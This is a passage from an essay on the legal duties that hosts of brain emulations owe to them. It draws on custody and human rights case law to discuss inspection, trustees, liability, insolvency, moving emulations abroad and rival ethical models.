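Something similar happened at the Topház care home in Hungary, where T.J., a woman with a severe intellectual disability who could not speak, had lived since she was ten. JURIST's *ECHR finds violation of right to life in case of woman* (2024) describes repeated injuries to her head and face from falls, pushes or hitting herself. Representatives of Validity Foundation, a disability rights organisation, found her there in 2017. Strasbourg Observers (2024) recounts that several state bodies also visited the home before she died in August 2018, in a hospital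 where she had gone for pneumonia treatment. At least ten residents died that year, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Hungary* (2024).

The visits did not save T.J. or Câmpeanu, but after them the authorities could not claim ignorance. In *Validity Foundation on behalf of T.J. v. Hungary* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities were fully aware of the neglect and of the particular risk to T.J. The European Disability Forum's *Hungarian court holds authorities responsible for abuses in residential institution* reports that Validity Foundation also sued in Budapest on behalf of 220 residents, and that a court there found three state authorities at fault for letting the abuses continue. A critical report may achieve nothing for years, so an inspectorate for hosts should be able to order changes or go to court itself.

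Inspectors also need to know who is being held. American states must report deaths in custody to the federal Department of Justice. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared one year's reports with public sources. It found nearly 1,000 deaths that appeared to be missing from the department's records: 341 in prisons and 649 during arrests. Seventy percent of the records that states had sent lacked at least one required item. A host could lose track of a copy even more easily, because a copy has no body or birth certificate and might run for only an afternoon. The law should require a host to register each emulation with an outside organization before first running it, and to account for it afterwards.

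### Giving an emulation access to outsiders

Inspectors who arrive at a prison unannounced may see the dirt before staff can clean it up. A host could conceal much more in much less time. If inspectors wait five minutes at reception, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed lives through three and a half days, during which the host can threaten or coach it. The host might instead restore a checkpoint from before the abuse. Inspectors would therefore need a permanent connection to the machines that lets them read the records and pause changes without asking the host.

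Inspectors would also need to talk to the emulation privately, perhaps on a separate machine in the same data centre that the inspectorate controls. The emulation would then return to the host with a memory of the conversation, which the host might be able to read. Restoring the emulation to its state before the interview would remove the memory, but it would also erase the person who had just asked for help. The best available protection is probably the tamper-evident log, which would show any reading of the emulation's memories after a visit, combined with heavy penalties for the host.

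The emulation should be able to send an encrypted message to an independent trustee at any time between visits. A host could block the message or restore a checkpoint from before the emulation decided to write. The trustee should therefore contact the emulation at unpredictable times and send an inspector if it does not answer. These checks would also help an emulation that, like T.J., cannot put a complaint into words, provided the trustee knows how it normally responds.

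The trustee that holds the entry checkpoint could also keep the inspectors' evidence, because evidence left with the host might disappear along with the emulation.

Finally, each emulation should have an independent representative from the day it first runs, because Câmpeanu's troubles worsened while he had none. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. Chomanski is sceptical of such official protectors, and the finding by a county commission that nothing was wrong with Câmpeanu's treatment supports his caution. Outside organisations should therefore also be able to sue on an emulation's behalf, even if they have never met it.

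Open standing has risks. A rival company might sue to learn a host's secrets, or an organisation friendly to the host might bring a weak case so that the host wins. An emulation might also not want strangers suing in its name. If it can be reached and can decide for itself, a court should ask whether it consents, in private and away from the host's machines. An outsider should be able to proceed without its consent only if it cannot answer, or if the host will not let anyone ask.

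### How often to look

At a speed factor of 1,000, hourly inspections are 1,000 subjective hours, or about 42 days, apart.

| Interval between checks outside | Interval for an emulation at a speed factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One hour | About 42 days |
| One week | About 19 years |
| One year, as in Winterwerp's renewals | 1,000 years |
| Four years, as between the first two committee visits to Poiana Mare | 4,000 years |

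Even hourly inspections would miss most short episodes of abuse. Six subjective hours of torment take 21.6 seconds of clock time. If an inspector looks in briefly once an hour, at a moment the host cannot predict, the chance of catching it is

21.6 ÷ 3,600 = 0.6%.

A later inspection may find no trace of the abuse if the host has restored a checkpoint.

The law could limit the speed instead. The highest permissible speed factor would be the longest acceptable subjective gap divided by the clock time between inspections. If an emulation should never go more than a subjective day without a check, and inspectors can manage one an hour, the limit is 24. An emulation that wants to think faster or earn more might object that this penalises it for its host's possible misconduct. One that controlled its own machine would have a good case for an exemption, but the limit seems easy to justify for a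 research copy.

### The inspector that forgets

A software inspector could work at the emulation's own speed. Bostrom and Shulman propose one that discards everything it has seen except its finding, which would also spare emulations from having a stranger remember their private lives. But discarding its memories creates problems that a human inspector does not have.

Their inspector would report only criminal activity, and so might have missed what was wrong at Poiana Mare. Romanian prosecutors investigated seventeen deaths there and detected no crime, but they found unheated rooms, food with too few calories and too few trained staff, all of which had contributed to fatal infections. A digital inspector should therefore report both crimes and breaches of published standards, such as limits on isolation.

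If the inspector reports a breach and then forgets the details, the host will deny the breach and nobody will be able to prove it in court. The Centre for Legal Resources could describe Câmpeanu's room because its monitors remembered what they saw and wrote it down. When the inspector finds a breach, it should first send the relevant evidence, sealed, to the trustee. It could then forget everything else. If it finds no breach, it could forget the whole inspection.

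A false report that all is well would be harder to discover, because no record would remain to check. The inspectorate could test the inspection program by planting fabricated logs of abuse among the real ones. It could also have a second team build another program to inspect the same machines. If the two programs disagreed, a human inspector would have to examine the machines.

A host could exploit the inspector's forgetting. If the inspector found a breach, the host could intercept the report, remove the signs of the breach and restart the inspection. The inspector would not notice, since it is supposed to remember nothing of earlier visits. The trustee could number each inspection and treat a missing report as a breach. Running the inspector on hardware that the host cannot tamper with would be safer still. Publishing the inspector's source code, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, lets everyone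 examine the program but does not prove that the host is running that version or showing it the real data.

The inspectorate should write the program, and the host should check that it leaks nothing. This adapts a proposal by Bostrom and Shulman for "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between distrustful parties. If both parties build one together, the more skilled party may hide a weakness in it that the other cannot detect, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled party design it and the more skilled party inspect it. The arrangement fails if the inspectorate cannot build a program that can interpret the data it collects.

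They also warn that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. An inspector cannot tell whether an encrypted file contains financial accounts or an emulated person. Early emulations would be hard to conceal while running, since each might need as much electricity as a data centre, but a paused one needs only storage. A host should therefore have to decrypt its files for the inspector or show that they are too small to contain an emulation.

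### Continuous checks and privacy

An inspector can do much of the work without understanding minds. For example, simple software could continuously check the host's log and measure the emulation's hours of contact with other people.

When emulations run fast, even rare monitoring errors become frequent. Software that checks an emulation once every subjective minute at a speed factor of 1,000 makes 1.44 million checks in an outside day. With one false alarm per million checks, a host with 1,000 emulations would get about 1,440 false alarms a day, far more than a small staff could investigate properly. Other software could easily dismiss some of them. For the rest, the system could slow the emulation to ordinary speed until a person had reviewed the alarm, though frequent slowing would be a nuisance to an emulation that had done nothing wrong.

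The records would also allow inferences about an emulation's private life. A list of contacts and sleeping hours, for example, could show that it had fallen in love or was looking for a new host. Bostrom and Shulman note that an AI might build a detailed model of somebody's inner thoughts from public behaviour, and so violate privacy "merely by thinking". The software should therefore check the records where they are stored, send only alarms to the inspectorate, and delete details of social contact after a short time.

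Some emulations will still want to live unwatched. They should be able to switch off the measurement of their social contact after confirming the choice privately with the trustee, but not the record of what the host does to them. If they could switch off that record, a host could keep asking until they agreed, and the record of its attempts would then end.

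## How duties of states reach private hosts

Ruth, the emulation whose host could not explain her missing memory, could not sue that host at the European Court of Human Rights, because human rights treaties bind states, not companies. But private firms and churches have long run prisons, clinics and schools, and the law has several ways of protecting the people inside them. Some of these protections would apply to a company that hosts emulations, though most assume the victim is already a legal person.

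### Work done for the state

In *Mr. Carlos Cabal and Mr. Marco Pasini Bertran v. Australia* (2003), the UN Human Rights Committee held that a state remains bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights when it contracts out "core State activities which involve the use of force and the detention of persons". The two men, wanted in Mexico for fraud, had fought extradition from Port Phillip Prison in the Australian state of Victoria, which the company Group 4 ran. The Committee raised the question itself; Australia had not argued that private operation of the prison relieved it of responsibility.

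The two men gained little from this. The Committee upheld only one of their complaints, which concerned an hour they spent together in a triangular holding cell roughly the size of a telephone booth, where they had to take turns sitting. According to Australia's human rights commission, that cell was at a different site, the Melbourne Custody Centre. Remedy Australia's *Cabal & Pasini v Australia (HRC, 2003)* rates the violation as partially remedied.

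The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to a psychiatric hospital in *Ximenes Lopes v. Brazil* (2006). Damião Ximenes Lopes, who was mentally ill, died in Casa de Reposo Guararapes, a private clinic that treated him under a contract with Brazil's public health system. The Court held that the clinic's staff were exercising state authority, so Brazil was directly liable for what they did. If he had paid for private treatment, Brazil would have been liable only for a failure to regulate and supervise the clinic, as states must do for all health care.

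If a health service paid a company to run emulations of its dying patients, or a prison service paid one to hold emulations, the state would by analogy be answerable for the actions of the company's engineers as if they were its own employees. Even so, a finding against the state may do little for the victim. Until September 2023, seventeen years after the judgment, the court supervised Brazil's duty to investigate and punish those responsible (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2023).

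### Private custodians whom the state did not hire

Most hosts would probably have no contract with a government. The private clinic in *Storck* was in a similar position. A father took his eighteen-year-old daughter to the clinic, in Bremen, in July 1977, and no court had authorised it to hold her. Staff fettered her after she tried to escape. When she did get out, in March 1979, the police brought her back by force.

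The European Court of Human Rights held Germany responsible on three grounds. The police had taken part in her detention, a German court had rejected her claim for damages without proper regard for her right to liberty, and Germany had failed to protect her from the clinic. The failure to protect her could have made Germany responsible even if no official had been involved.

Germany replied that it had protected her because unlawful detention was a crime carrying up to ten years in prison, victims could sue, and private clinics needed a licence. The court answered that punishment and damages come too late for someone whom strong drugs have left unable to seek help. It also found licensing insufficient without regular, competent checks on whether the clinic was justified in holding and treating each patient. Bremen's safeguards covered patients sent to hospital by court order but not those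 a clinic held without one, who needed them more. An inspectorate for hosts would repeat this mistake if it visited only the emulations that hosts admitted to confining.

A host could defend itself with the German court's reasons for rejecting the claim. The court decided that the woman had implicitly made a contract with the clinic by staying, and that she had sued too late because she had known all along that the clinic was holding her against her will. The European Court of Human Rights pointed out that these findings contradict each other. She had also been unable to speak for more than eleven years, and couldn't get her medical file before she sued.

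A host could make the time limit for suing even more unfair by pausing the emulation. If an emulation has three years to sue and its host pauses it for four, the limit expires during the pause. The time should therefore not run while the host controls the emulation.

*O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014) shows that a state can be responsible for abuse it knew nothing about. In 1973, the principal of an Irish primary school sexually assaulted Louise O'Keeffe, a nine-year-old pupil, about twenty times over six months. The state funded the school and set its curriculum, but the Catholic Church owned and managed it. The manager, a local priest, received a complaint about the principal in 1971 but did not tell any state authority. A school inspector visited six times between 1969 and 1973, but his job was to assess the teaching, and nobody complained to him.

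The European Court of Human Rights agreed with Ireland that the authorities could not have known about this teacher, so they had not breached the operational duty. But they knew from prosecutions that adults often abused children. Ireland had still left almost all its primary schools under private management without an effective way to detect abuse and report it to a state body, and in its guidance it told parents to take complaints to the manager. The court found a violation of Article 3. O'Keeffe had to prove only that better rules had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that they would have saved her.

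Ireland also argued that she had chosen the school. The court replied that she had no realistic alternative, and that choosing an approved school would not have released the state from its duty anyway. A government might likewise argue that emulations choose their hosts. On the court's reasoning, that choice would not excuse the government from regulating the hosts, especially if only one or two companies could run a human emulation.

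By analogy, a government that knows engineers could torment an emulation and erase its memory of the abuse should not leave hosts to handle all complaints themselves. But this assumes that the "everyone" whom the Convention protects includes emulations.

### Life Esidimeni

For decades, the South African province of Gauteng had paid a private company, Life Esidimeni, to care for long-term psychiatric patients. In 2015, the provincial health department decided to end the contract, saying it wanted to save money and care for patients in the community. In the first half of 2016, it hurriedly moved most of the patients, many to small charities that lacked the staff and money to look after them. Psychiatrists, families and campaigners had warned against the plan, and some had gone to court to stop it.

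Patients went without enough food, warmth or medicine. Some arrived without medical records, and families spent weeks trying to find their relatives. South Africa's health ombudsman reported in February 2017 that all 27 charities that took them in had operated under invalid licences.

The government agreed to arbitration before Dikgang Moseneke, a former deputy chief justice. In March 2018, he found that 144 patients had died and that the department had exposed 1,418 others to torture, trauma and ill health. He awarded each claimant 1 million rand in constitutional damages, on top of the 200,000 rand the government had already accepted it owed for funeral costs and suffering. In July 2024, an inquest judge found that negligence by the province's former health minister and its former head of mental health had caused nine of the deaths. An inquest cannot convict anyone, so prosecutors had to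 decide whether to bring charges.

Life Esidimeni was itself a private contractor, so the disaster is poor evidence that private care is more dangerous than public care. The patients came to harm because officials moved them to cheaper providers without finding out whether those providers could care for them. A government that paid for a thousand emulations might be similarly tempted by a host that charged half as much. Before moving them all, it should have engineers test the new host's machines, then move a few emulations and have someone independent talk to them. The old host should keep operating until then so that any emulation that fares badly can return.

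### Duties in negligence

Private law can bind a company directly. In the United States, the American Law Institute summarises the law of civil wrongs in its *Restatements of Torts*, which courts often follow although they are not binding. Under the second *Restatement* (1965), anyone who takes custody of another person, and so deprives him of his "normal opportunities for protection", must take reasonable steps to protect him from physical harm. This duty applies whether the custodian is required by law to take custody or does so voluntarily, so a private company can owe it.

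That wording fits an emulation badly because, like Nicholas Romeo, an emulation never had normal opportunities for protection. The third *Restatement*'s version, published in 2012, drops the phrase and requires that the custodian have a "superior ability to protect" the person. A host clearly has that ability. But the third *Restatement* defines physical harm as damage to a human body or to property. A court that applied this definition literally could treat a corrupted memory as damage to the host's disk and overlook the injury to the emulation.

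A host might also blame a contractor. In July 2000, a ten-year-old girl got into difficulty during a school swimming lesson in Essex and suffered a serious brain injury. An outside business had supplied the swimming teacher and lifeguard, and the council responsible for the school denied liability for any negligence by either of them.

The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) allowed her claim to go ahead, though the facts still had to be decided at trial. It held that the council owed her a *non-delegable duty*, which means that it could pay others to do the work but remained responsible for whether they did it carefully. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, set out five conditions for such a duty:

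1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection.
2. An existing relationship places the claimant in the defendant's custody or care and implies a duty to protect.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has delegated an essential part of the duty to somebody else, along with the control over the claimant that goes with it.
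5. That person was negligent in performing the delegated task itself.

He expected prisoners and care-home residents to qualify. To see whether an emulation would, suppose Ruth's host pays another firm to save her checkpoints every night. For a month, the firm's software writes unreadable files. Then a machine fails, and Ruth loses that month.

Ruth meets the first condition because she depends on her host for everything. She meets the second because the host has taken charge of running her, which implies a duty to keep her safe. An emulation that ran itself on rented machines would not meet the second condition. Ruth meets the third because she had no say in choosing the backup firm. An emulation that picked its own backup firm would probably have to sue that firm instead.

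The fourth condition is the hardest to judge. Preserving Ruth's data is an essential part of looking after her, and the firm has some control over her because it holds copies that it could restart or destroy. The company that supplies the host's electricity has no such control, and is more like the bus drivers and museums that Sumption mentions, for whose negligence a school is not liable. Ruth meets the fifth condition because the firm was careless in saving checkpoints, which the host had hired it to do. She would not have met it if the firm had only leaked her billing address.

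If the law treated Ruth as a person and her loss as an injury, the host would therefore be liable even if it had chosen the firm carefully. It could recover the damages from the firm under their contract, but Ruth's claim against the host would not depend on that.

A host might try to avoid this by describing itself as a broker. The UK Supreme Court distinguished between providing a service and arranging one, and approved an earlier decision that the Ministry of Defence was not liable for a hospital it had paid to treat soldiers and their families. But the hospital cases depended on who had actually taken charge of the patient. A company that sets an emulation's speed factor and decides whom it may talk to has taken charge of it, regardless of how the contract describes the company's role.

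### Criminal liability for a death

Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company or other organisation also commits a crime if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the breach. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and the court can order the organisation to fix what went wrong and publicise its conviction.

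The UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 has a provision for custody, in force since September 2011. It covers people in prisons, police cells, immigration detention and secure accommodation for children, as well as detained patients and prisoners in transit. A company running a private prison can therefore be prosecuted just as a public prison service can. Ministers can extend the list to other people whose liberty is restricted. The Act also covers duties that a company owes as a supplier of services, so prosecutors might not need the custody provision to bring a case against a commercial host.

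In either case, prosecutors would have to show that a "person" had died. A court that gave those words their ordinary meaning would probably acquit a host that had erased every copy of an emulation, and judges are especially reluctant to stretch the definition of a crime. Parliament would have to define an emulation as a person for this purpose and specify whether erasing it counts as a death if a checkpoint survives.

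### Dividing duties among companies

An early emulation may well depend on three companies: an *operator* that takes it in and runs its software, a cloud provider that rents out the processors and storage, and a data-centre owner that supplies the building, power and cooling. The table shows roughly how duties based on control would divide among them. This division is an inference from the custody cases and *Woodland*.

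| Company | What it controls | What it should owe the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Speed factor, pauses, checkpoints, editing, surroundings and messages | All of a custodian's duties, including for work it passes to others |
| **Cloud provider** | Which machines run the emulation, and whether they keep running; possibly access to its memory | Security, separate records of pauses and copying, and no shutdown without warning |
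| **Data-centre owner** | Power, cooling and entry to the building | Backup power, guarded entry, and warning of any planned interruption |

Encryption can reduce a cloud provider's duties. If the provider's hardware encrypts an emulation's memory and the provider has no key, the provider cannot read or edit that memory and should not have to answer for an edit, though it can still switch the machine off.

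A cloud provider may not know that one of its customers is running a person. Making the provider a custodian without its knowledge would be harsh, and under *Osman* an authority's responsibility depends on what it knew or should have known. Since a paused emulation is easy to mistake for ordinary encrypted data, the operator should have to tell the other two companies what they are holding.

If an operator's payment fails, the cloud provider's billing system might suspend the account after thirty days and delete its files after ninety, killing the emulation without anyone at the provider having decided to do so. Once the provider has received notice, it should have to exempt the emulation from automatic deletion and alert the inspectorate. It could still suspend the operator's other services and sue for the money.

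Allocating duties by control also gives companies a reason to split control until none of them seems to have enough to owe much. *Woodland* offers a defence against this, because the operator would remain responsible for work it delegated. Lord Sumption held that the defendant must have control over the claimant, but need not control the place where the injury happens. An operator that rents all its machines would therefore owe the same duties as one that owns its data centre. The other two companies' duties should add to the operator's and never reduce them.

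### Insolvency and closure

If a company hosting emulations fails, a creditor such as a bank might come to own them, because the law could treat their files as the company's assets. Prisoners do not become a creditor's property when the company running their prison fails. A liquidator, whose job is to turn the host's assets into money for its creditors, might sell a skilled emulation for a high price or stop paying for electricity. Lawmakers would have to provide that creditors can take a host's machines but never the emulations on them, and that nobody can take the machines until the emulations have moved.

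Care homes offer a precedent. When Southern Cross, then the largest care-home company in the United Kingdom, collapsed in 2011, about 31,000 residents faced losing their homes until other companies took them over. The Care Act 2014 now requires local councils in England to meet people's needs temporarily if their care provider fails and can no longer look after them, including people who had been paying for their own care. A state could similarly appoint a host of last resort, though in the early years there might be no other host with a large enough machine.

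Pausing an emulation would give time to find it a new host. At an illustrative price of $5 per terabyte a month, storing an emulation of one to three petabytes would cost $5,000 to $15,000 a month, probably a small fraction of the cost of running it. An independent trustee could hold a reserve to pay for a year's storage and a transfer. But everyone might then regard the problem as solved, even though a liquidator has no reason to restart an emulation and relatives may not be able to afford to. The state should have to find a new host by a fixed date, just as it would have to find somewhere for the patients of a bankrupt hospital.

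Hosts will also close for ordinary business reasons, and the notice they give has to suit the emulation's speed. Ninety days' notice gives an emulation with a speed factor of 0.01 less than 22 subjective hours to find a new host, compare contracts and say goodbye to its friends. The host should offer to run the emulation faster during the notice period, or give it more notice.

### Servers abroad

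A host could escape a strict law by moving its emulations to a country with a lax one. Sending an emulation of one to three petabytes over a link of one terabit a second takes between two and seven hours, which is faster than most courts can act. A host could also pause the emulation and ship it on 34 to 100 encrypted hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which customs officers could not read.

Human rights treaties mainly protect people in a state's territory, so the country with the servers would usually have the first duty to protect the emulation. If the host moved the emulation abroad, the country it left might also be responsible. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that the United Kingdom would violate Article 3 if it extradited a man to face years on death row in Virginia. That transfer would have been made by the government itself, whereas a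 host would move an emulation without asking anyone. But a state that licensed the host, knew of the danger and made no rule against such transfers would be in a position rather like Ireland's in *O'Keeffe*.

A company that operates abroad can also face pressure from non-binding rules. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses wherever they work. Campaigners relied on these principles against Broadspectrum, a contractor in Australia's offshore detention centres. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Extraterritorial detention contracting in Australia & the UN Guiding Principles* sets out their argument that the company had to end its operations there and remedy past abuses. A host could not safely end its foreign operations just by switching off its servers there, because that would stop the emulations it was supposed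 to protect. It would have to bring them home first.

European data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. A similar rule for emulations could require a host to get permission before each move, show that the destination has an inspectorate with access to the servers, and leave the encryption key with a trustee in the home country until the inspectorate confirms that the emulation has arrived. The trustee's control of the key would be the most important of these safeguards, though it would not stop a host that had secretly kept its own key.

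### Public functions and private contracts

In the United Kingdom, a victim can sometimes sue a private company directly under human rights law. The Human Rights Act 1998 binds public authorities, including private bodies that perform "functions of a public nature". Judges decide case by case which functions qualify, considering factors such as public funding and statutory powers. In 2007, the House of Lords held that a private care home was not performing a public function, even though a council had placed the resident there and paid for the care. Parliament reversed the result for care homes the following year.

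The case of Paul Sammut, who had schizophrenia, shows a remaining gap in human rights protection. In 2018 he moved from a National Health Service (NHS) facility to one run by a private company, Next Steps, where he was deprived of his liberty without the necessary authorisation. He died there from the side effects of clozapine, an antipsychotic drug that requires close monitoring. His estate sued, but in 2024 the High Court dismissed the human rights claim against Next Steps, partly because the detention was unauthorised. Peck's *Contracting Out, Opting Out* explains that a psychiatric hospital performs a public function when it uses legal powers of detention, but the judge reasoned that Next Steps had no lawful power to detain Sammut and so could not have been exercising one.

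Section 51 of the *Mental Health Act 2025*, in force since 6 April 2026, closes part of this gap. A registered care provider now counts as performing a public function when it provides aftercare under mental health law, as Next Steps did. The same applies when it assesses or treats a hospital in-patient for a mental disorder, but only if an NHS body arranges or pays for the care. The section does not cover in-patients who pay for themselves. Peck argues that it also leaves out people who receive private mental health care in prisons and immigration detention, and that Parliament should look at what a provider does instead of where its money comes from.

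Whether a state's duties reach private providers affects many people. BIHR, a British human rights charity, cites a 2024 Oxford study which found that private and voluntary providers run 96% of residential services in adult social care.

If the law recognised emulations as persons, the existing rules could cover a host working for a prison service or the NHS with little change. It is less certain that they would cover a university laboratory with a government grant, since public money is only one of the factors that judges consider. They would almost certainly not cover a commercial host whose customers pay their own fees. Its emulations would have to rely on contract and negligence law and any state supervision, none of which would give them the right to sue the host for violating their human rights.

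Only new legislation could give an emulation that right. Parliament could borrow the wording of section 51 and treat anyone who controls an emulation as performing a public function, whoever pays. But this would make a man who hosts his late wife's emulation at home a public authority. In an early case on the Human Rights Act, Lord Woolf warned against treating private bodies as public merely because they do what a public body might otherwise do. It might be better to leave human rights law unchanged and write a separate code that requires hosts to protect and provide for emulations, keep records and allow transfers, with less paperwork for families. Family hosts should still be subject to inspection, because private homes can be as dangerous as institutions and the widower could pause or edit his wife as easily as a company could.

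Whatever form the law takes, it should define a host by what the host can do to an emulation. If the law applied only to hosts with a licence or a valid contract, it would repeat the mistake in Sammut's case, and a thief running a stolen copy would owe that copy none of a host's duties.

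## Custody compared with other models of the host's duties

Philosophers who write about emulations have mostly drawn their models of hosts' duties from outside prisons. They have compared hosts to parents and gods, proposed that emulations own their hardware, and suggested protective services or competing security firms. Under all of these models, a host must not torment an emulation for fun, but the models differ more on what a host owes if it runs out of money.

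Suppose a company scanned a dying man's brain at his request and has run the emulation, called Owen, at ordinary speed ever since. Owen used to pay his way by translating contracts, but cheaper software has taken the work. Running him costs $100,000 a month, and the company is nearly insolvent. It wants to cut his speed factor to 0.01, which would reduce the bill for processing to about $1,000. Owen objects. The change would not hurt, but the donor's daughter, whom he regards as his own, is ten, and she would turn eighteen after 29 days of his life. He may leave if he likes, but no other host will take him without payment. (The figures are invented.)

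### Parents and gods

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe a similar case. You build a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000, and it costs $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, you reply that it owes you its life and should be thankful for the time it has had.

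Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who decide on their son's ninth birthday that they would rather have a boat. Nobody else can easily take him, so they kill him painlessly. The parents argue that they would never have had him if they had known they must support him until he was eighteen, and that he had eight happy years. Schwitzgebel and Garza find this odious. In their view, creating a humanlike mind is about as irrevocable as having a child, and the creator owes that mind more than they owe a stranger. The same applies to someone who buys and launches such a mind or adopts it from a previous caretaker, so Owen's host could not escape these duties by selling him.

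The company therefore may not delete Owen to save money, but it might be allowed to slow him. Parents who lose their income may move the family to a smaller flat, though they should first give up luxuries such as a boat. By the same reasoning, the company could slow Owen only after it stopped paying dividends and bonuses, and it would have to restore his speed when it could afford to. But parents may decide where a ten-year-old lives, whereas Owen is an adult who has said no. Schwitzgebel and Garza concede that the comparison with parents is weaker for a mind capable of mature judgment from the start.

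They think the duties of a god may fit better for someone who runs a whole simulated world and can adjust its inhabitants' psychology or return to a save point. These duties probably include making sure that nobody in the world suffers needlessly. A god could slow Owen with a clearer conscience than a parent could, because Owen would not suffer from the slowness itself, though he might grieve over what he had missed.

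### Owning the hardware

Sandberg (2014) proposed in *Ethics of brain emulations* that emulated persons should have strict privacy and either own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it. He reasoned that the hardware is "in a sense their physical bodies" (quoted in Chomanski). Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help to enforce these protections.

If the machine is Owen's body, slowing it without his consent is like sedating him, and the company is not allowed to do it. But the company could still stop paying for the electricity the machine needs to run, because ownership protects Owen from interference without entitling him to support.

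Ownership might help Owen earn a living, however. A machine that can run a human emulation is valuable, so he could run for twelve hours a day and rent out the processors for the other twelve. This would also slow him, but he would have chosen it and could end it. Somebody would first have to give him the machine, though, and it may fill a data centre. Legal protection without ownership would be cheaper. It would make him more like a tenant with a secure lease, though such tenants usually have to pay rent.

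A right to live in real time would settle the matter more directly, because the company would have to keep Owen running at ordinary speed. Gizmodo's article on Sandberg suggests adding this right to a list its writer proposed in 2010, which already included a right not to be shut down against one's will. The list does not cover who should pay if the company cannot.

### A protective service

Bostrom and Shulman propose an equivalent of child-protection services for digital minds because a host could create, imprison and mistreat them without anyone outside noticing. This is a good reason to inspect private computers, but nobody is hiding Owen. A child-protection officer who visits a poor family normally checks for neglect, and poverty alone is not neglect. If she visited Owen, she would find him in good health and pleasant surroundings, and she might well close the case.

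She could intervene if the law defined slowing as a form of harm. But her strongest power would be to remove Owen from the company, and she would have nowhere to put him unless the state paid for foster hosts.

### The genie's offer

Chomanski is more interested in who will make hosts behave well. In his story, a man called Balthasar lives in a world with many frozen embryos that will probably never develop. A genie offers to turn one into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device in the child's brain that lets Balthasar, and no one else, change the child's personality or kill the child. If Balthasar refuses, the embryo loses its chance of a human life.

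Chomanski considers separately whether Balthasar may accept the genie's offer and whether the genie may make it. The first is a question of personal morality, while the second is whether to set up a system that gives people such power. If everyone in Balthasar's world is perfectly just, the genie does not need to vet him or check on him afterwards. If everyone is a sadist, monitors would not help, because they would be sadists too. With ordinary people, the genie should make the offer only if it can give Balthasar selfish reasons to treat the child well.

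Chomanski doubts that officials would do a good job of licensing hosts, monitoring them and punishing abuse. Companies with money at stake could capture a licensing board, as critics fear would happen if parents needed licences. He cites studies that found that mandatory abuse reporting and child-protection investigations had no effect on children's well-being, and adds that hosts would lack the affection that restrains most parents. Research ethics boards are no better as a model, because nobody has a workable way to measure how well they protect people. Citizens could in principle challenge bad policies, but he thinks most voters would neither understand nor care how emulations were doing.

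He would instead let emulations hire protection. Those able to work could pay a security firm from their earnings and switch if it served them badly. Each firm would watch how its rivals' customers were faring, because a neglected emulation might switch to it. Firms might also look for secret laboratories by checking for their energy use. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, which would make governments compete for their taxes.

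Owen has no earnings, so no firm would profit by protecting him. Chomanski mentions that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could arrange protection for their emulated selves before the scan. Owen's donor could have paid for ten years of it. For emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue abusive creators and keep part of the damages. The law could allow the same for penniless emulated humans, but suing a nearly insolvent company would be pointless unless it had liability insurance. Chomanski mentions such insurance for a different reason, that outsiders who profit from lawsuits might want abuse to continue.

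### Slowing Owen under custody law

Owen is free to leave only in theory, like the asylum seekers at the Paris airport, so the company would probably have a custodian's duties. The UN Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Court both reject lack of money as an excuse for conditions below the minimum. But no court has set a minimum pace of life, because no prison could change how fast a detainee's life runs. If the company slowed Owen down, he would be as warm, fed and sociable as before, measured in his own time.

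Owen would lose his place in the outside world, above all in his daughter's childhood. Custody law protects family contact, and under *Kudła* a custodian may not impose more hardship than detention unavoidably involves. The company would therefore have to show that it could not afford a less harmful option, submit its decision to independent review, and restore Owen's speed when its finances recovered.

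The standard in *Kudła* would also affect how the company slowed him. If it ran him continuously at a hundredth of ordinary speed, a one-minute answer to his daughter would take him an hour and forty minutes. For much the same amount of processing, it could run him at ordinary speed for

24 × 60 × 0.01 = 14.4 minutes a day,

which is long enough for a phone call. Loading a petabyte-sized emulation every day might use up much of the saving, in which case one session of about 100 minutes a week would be better. Owen would miss just as much of her life, but he could talk to her.

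None of the writers discusses this case, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their proposals.

| Model | May the company slow Owen? | Who pays for him? |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent** | Only after giving up its own luxuries | The company, as far as it can |
| **God** | Probably, if he does not suffer | The company |
| **Hardware ownership** | Only with his consent | Owen |
| **Protective service** | Probably, if he is otherwise well | The company, or the state if it removes him |
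| **Competing agencies** | Yes, unless somebody has bought him protection | Owen, or his donor in advance |
| **Custody** | Only if unavoidable, under review and with family contact | The company, then perhaps the state |

The "perhaps" in the last row marks a serious gap. A government that imprisons someone has chosen to hold him and can raise taxes to feed him, but the government never chose to hold Owen. One can argue from *O'Keeffe* that the government should have regulated the company, but not that the government must pay $100,000 a month.

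### Whether officials can do better than hosts

Chomanski's strongest objection to legal protection is that the officials enforcing it would be ordinary people, whom we can't count on any more than hosts to put an emulation's welfare before their own interests. This is a good argument against putting one agency in charge.

Custody law limits the damage a bad official can do in two ways. First, the custodian has to explain any harm, so an inspector does not have to discover what happened. Even a lazy inspector who knows nothing about brain models can notice that three days of logs are missing, and a court can then hold the host responsible. Second, no official's opinion is final. A private organisation took Câmpeanu's case past the county, the prosecutors and the Romanian courts to judges from other countries, who had no stake in the hospital's reputation. It did not need most Romanian voters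 to care about him, so Chomanski's doubts about voters matter less here.

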